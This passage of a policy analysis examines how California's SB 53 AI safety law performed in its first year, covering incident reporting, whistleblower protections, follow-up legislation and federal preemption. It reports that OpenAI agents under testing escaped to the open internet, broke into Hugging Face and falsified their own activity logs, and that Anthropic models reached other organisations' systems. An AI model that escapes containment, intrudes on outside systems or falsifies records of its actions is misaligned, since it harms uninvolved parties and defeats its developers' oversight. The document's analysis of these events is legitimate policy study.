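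Anthropic made the best case for the law in a letter that the committee quoted. It argued that without SB 53, competition could push companies to "dial back" their safety work and tell the public less. A company can abandon a voluntary promise without telling anyone, but under SB 53 it risks a penalty if it breaks its published framework, and it must publish and justify any change that weakens the framework. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument, since it already followed most of these practices and the law would hold its rivals to them too. But the statute does contain these requirements, and they address the fragility that Newman and her co-authors had described in 2023.

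Anthropic's argument about companies quietly lowering their standards is persuasive, but it doesn't solve the problem of weak promises. A company can still lower its standards openly if it is willing to accept the criticism, and a company that never promised much has little to weaken. SB 53 is most useful where the voluntary commitments it builds on were already demanding.

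## Has SB 53 brought signs of danger to light in time?

Nothing on the public record shows that SB 53 revealed a danger in time during its first eleven months. The clearest warning of 2026 came in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The two companies disclosed the break-in voluntarily, and Cal OES concluded that the law did not require a report. Newman had predicted that SB 53 would produce public information that helps people notice threats early. Public information did help that summer, but companies did not release it because of SB 53.

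### What developers have published and reported

A month after the law took effect, Wiener said it was too soon to judge it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*. By August, Cal OES had opened a secure portal where developers and the public can file reports. At a joint hearing of two Assembly committees on August 10, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of Cal OES, whether any reports had come in. Snow replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their recent incidents but gave no number, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He also said that Cal OES "can receive" developers' quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but did not say whether it had received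 any.

Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Anyone can check whether a developer has posted a framework, but it is much harder to find out whether the developer follows it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had warned of this in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), arguing that the state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group also quoted Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough".

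SB 53 exempts incident reports, assessments of internal use and employees' reports from the Public Records Act, so these filings will stay out of public view for some time. CalMatters reported that lawmakers can see incident reports, but possibly with redactions. The first yearly summaries are due in 2027.

Companies have meanwhile weakened some of the voluntary commitments that Newman expected SB 53 to build on. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger points. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported this in July. Some of the changes may predate the law, which does not forbid them.

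The best evidence in Newman's favour is an announcement from OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), the company had said by late August that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical safety threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, and that it had paused some internal work until it had stronger security controls. A public warning about an unreleased model is the kind of early sign Newman had in mind. SB 53 makes large developers publish their thresholds, which helps outsiders understand such announcements. But it does not require a company to announce that an unreleased model has crossed one, and OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny after July, so the law was probably only a small part of the reason for the warning.

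On November 10, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a study of SB 53's implementation by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026). They call the law a "critical first step" and judge it mainly as a way to produce evidence. AI changes so quickly, they argue, that lawmakers who act early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed. Requiring companies to share what they know should ease this dilemma. According to the study, California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be, which companies such rules should cover and how officials should sort incident reports. It also needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents.

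The study's writers are sympathetic to the law's approach, and some of them helped design it. Scott Singer and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar worked on the California Report. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and another of the writers, Michael Chen, now works at Cal OES. Their finding that the state may not hear enough about serious incidents is therefore harder to dismiss than it would be if it came from the law's opponents.

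### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

The dates below come from Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, and *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for the August hearing.

- May: OpenAI detects irregular activity by its agents.
- July 9–13: During an internal test of hacking ability, agents reach the open internet and break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.
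- July 16: Hugging Face discloses the breach.
- July 21: OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible.
- July 30: Anthropic discloses three cases in which its own models gained access to other organisations' systems.
- August 10: Cal OES tells the Assembly that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report.
- Late August: METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations that OpenAI let in to investigate, publish their findings.

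Because nobody was hurt, the incident could have been reportable only under SB 53's provision on models that deceive their developers. The provision applies only if the deception occurs outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

SB 53 excludes only tests designed to provoke the deception itself, so KQED overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking ability, so the requirement that the deception occur outside such a test was arguably met. They thought the condition about catastrophic risk was the hardest to satisfy. The financial damage was limited, and the incident fell far short of the scale of harm that the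 law defines as catastrophic.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, outsiders did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The investigators later found that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, Mission Local reported. This evidence of deception became public only after Cal OES had given its view to the Assembly. It strengthens the case that OpenAI should have reported, but it doesn't settle whether the incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so Cal OES's reading is still defensible. But a developer has to apply the same vague test to itself, and it has good reasons to decide that it need not report.

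A spokesperson for Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 does not aim to capture all security incidents at AI companies. That is reasonable as a general rule, and the Working Group had warned that too many minor reports could hide the serious ones. But this incident was not minor, because it was one of the first publicly known cases of frontier models attacking an uninvolved company without human direction. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events such as loss of control or model theft even when nobody is harmed. They argue that officials often need a report to find out whether deception or a higher risk was involved, so the law should not make reporting depend on those findings. New York and Illinois copied California's definition, and their laws have the same gap.

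Even if SB 53 had applied, the public would have learned less from it than from OpenAI's announcement. An incident report under the law is confidential and needs to contain little more than the date and a short summary, whereas OpenAI publicly disclosed the intrusion eight days after it ended. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more helpful than anything the state would get under SB 53.

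OpenAI's disclosure also led Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test logs, where it found the three incidents it announced on July 30. Newman had expected public information to expose other incidents in much this way. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, told the Assembly that one of the three involved a model below the frontier and asked whether SB 53's computing threshold should be lower.

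Still, a company that discloses voluntarily can choose what to leave out. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood's investigation to June 26 through July 13, which excluded the warning signs from May. The investigators also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident that the company had not disclosed, in which agents took over a German website. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover that incident either. OpenAI had to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment it made of the catastrophic risk from using these models internally, but the public cannot find out whether such a summary mentioned the trouble in May. Attorney General Rob Bonta has since opened an investigation into the July incident.

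Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong but did not regard the work as done, because AI was changing so fast. By September he was more critical of the compromise behind it. He told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He has a point about oversight, because SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits from January 2026, months before the first warning signs. An auditor might have found the weaknesses, but might equally not have finished a first audit by July. Representative Zoe Lofgren, who had argued in 2024 that there was little evidence for the dangers SB 1047 addressed, said she did not regret opposing it.

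### Whistleblowers

SB 53 relies heavily on employees to report when companies break their promises. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments weakened safeguards that critics wanted and narrowed who qualifies for protection. Contractors lost protection, and employees qualify only if they work on the risk of critical safety incidents.

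A safety analyst who saw the May warning signs at OpenAI could have used the new protections by showing reasonable cause to believe that the signs pointed to a specific and substantial danger. Those protections would not have covered a contractor who ran the same tests or an engineer with no responsibility for safety.

Wiener defended the provisions before the Assembly committee in September 2025 by saying that they also apply to smaller models, whereas most of the bill covers only frontier models (CalMatters transcript). His point became somewhat stronger after Anthropic's disclosure, because a concerned employee does not have to wait until a model crosses the computing threshold. But it does not address the criticism, which was about the range of people covered.

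AI workers have been willing to speak openly. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, and an Anthropic researcher resigned in September with a public warning. These public statements do not show whether anyone has used the confidential channels in SB 53.

### California's next steps

Two years after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom revived several of its ideas. Some of the new measures are law, and others are only proposals.

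| Measure | What it does | Gap in SB 53 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, signed September 9, 2026 | Sets criteria for the state to recognise independent organisations that assess AI systems | No outside check on developers' safety claims | Assessment is voluntary |
| AB 1405, signed September 9, 2026 | Creates a state register of AI auditors and bars others from auditing compliance with state law | No rules on who is fit to check compliance | The register is due only by January 1, 2029 |
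| Executive Order N-9-26, September 18, 2026 | Tells state agencies to draft changes to the law by November 16 | Narrow incident list, no required verification, no shutdown rule | Asks only for proposals |
| Recommendations, November 18, 2026 | Propose state safety standards, mandatory outside testing, wider incident reporting and shutdown powers | No minimum safety standard and too few early reports | Need new legislation |

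SB 813 and AB 1405 partly replace the audits that legislators had cut from SB 53. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that the bills would add a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing. That objection is reasonable for AI standards in general but weaker against AB 1405, which concerns audits of compliance with California's own laws. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, supported both bills. In August it asked the state to amend SB 53 and "expand safeguards", according to Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026).

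Newsom's executive order came closest to addressing what went wrong in July. Kuang (2026) writes in *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules* that he asked for ways to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents". He also asked how the state could require outside evaluators, independent checks of the safety frameworks and an emergency "kill switch", an idea from the bill he had vetoed.

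The resulting recommendations, described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), go further. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

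Testing during development would have been the most useful change in July, since one of the models involved was unreleased. With wider incident reporting, the state would learn of such events sooner, but the public would learn more only if lawmakers also relaxed the confidentiality rules. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

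The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, defended the narrower approach in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, arguing that disclosure leaves room for experiment and lets lawmakers base rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. This is a good argument for starting with transparency, but it depends on the state hearing about those demonstrated risks, and in July the state heard because OpenAI volunteered the information.

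### Federal attempts to override state laws

The federal government could halt SB 53 before the first summaries appear. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Secretary of Commerce to evaluate state AI laws, and signalled that states with onerous ones could lose some federal funding, including money for broadband. On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the proposal would leave states several powers, such as those over child protection, consumer fraud and government purchasing. SB 53's safety reports do not clearly fall under any of these.

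Congress could also adopt SB 53 as the national standard and forbid states from going further. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed that idea because the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The July incident is another reason to oppose it, because a federal copy would spread the same reporting gap nationwide and could block the changes California is now considering. Newsom wants Congress to adopt the November recommendations, or at least to treat them as a minimum that states may exceed.

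### Berkeley's part in the later work, and Newman's

On April 17, 2025, 21 people signed a letter supporting SB 813, including Stuart Russell and Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and the three professors who had joined Russell's letter for SB 1047. The letter, published by Fathom (2025), called the scheme "entirely voluntary" and said that developers who opted in would receive certain legal protections. The signatories supported the bill as it stood then, 17 months before Newsom signed it. Newman did not sign the letter, but that does not show whether she supported the bill.

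Two Berkeley researchers contributed to the Carnegie study, Dawn Song as an adviser and Nada Madkour as one of the writers. Madkour was also a co-author, with Newman, of the 2025 paper on thresholds for intolerable risk. The study lists her affiliation only as the University of California, Berkeley, and doesn't specify whether she belongs to Newman's centre. The governor's office named four outside experts as advisers on the November recommendations, none of them from Berkeley. One of the four, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, had signed the letter for SB 813 with Russell.

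Newman was not among the invited witnesses at the August hearing, who came from OpenAI, Anthropic, the security company Palo Alto Networks, Cal OES and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Her contributor page at Tech Policy Press describes her work on AI governance and security but does not include her view of SB 53. She is not known to have commented publicly on the law's performance, the July incident or federal override since her endorsement in September 2025, so it is unknown whether she still expects SB 53 to work as she predicted.
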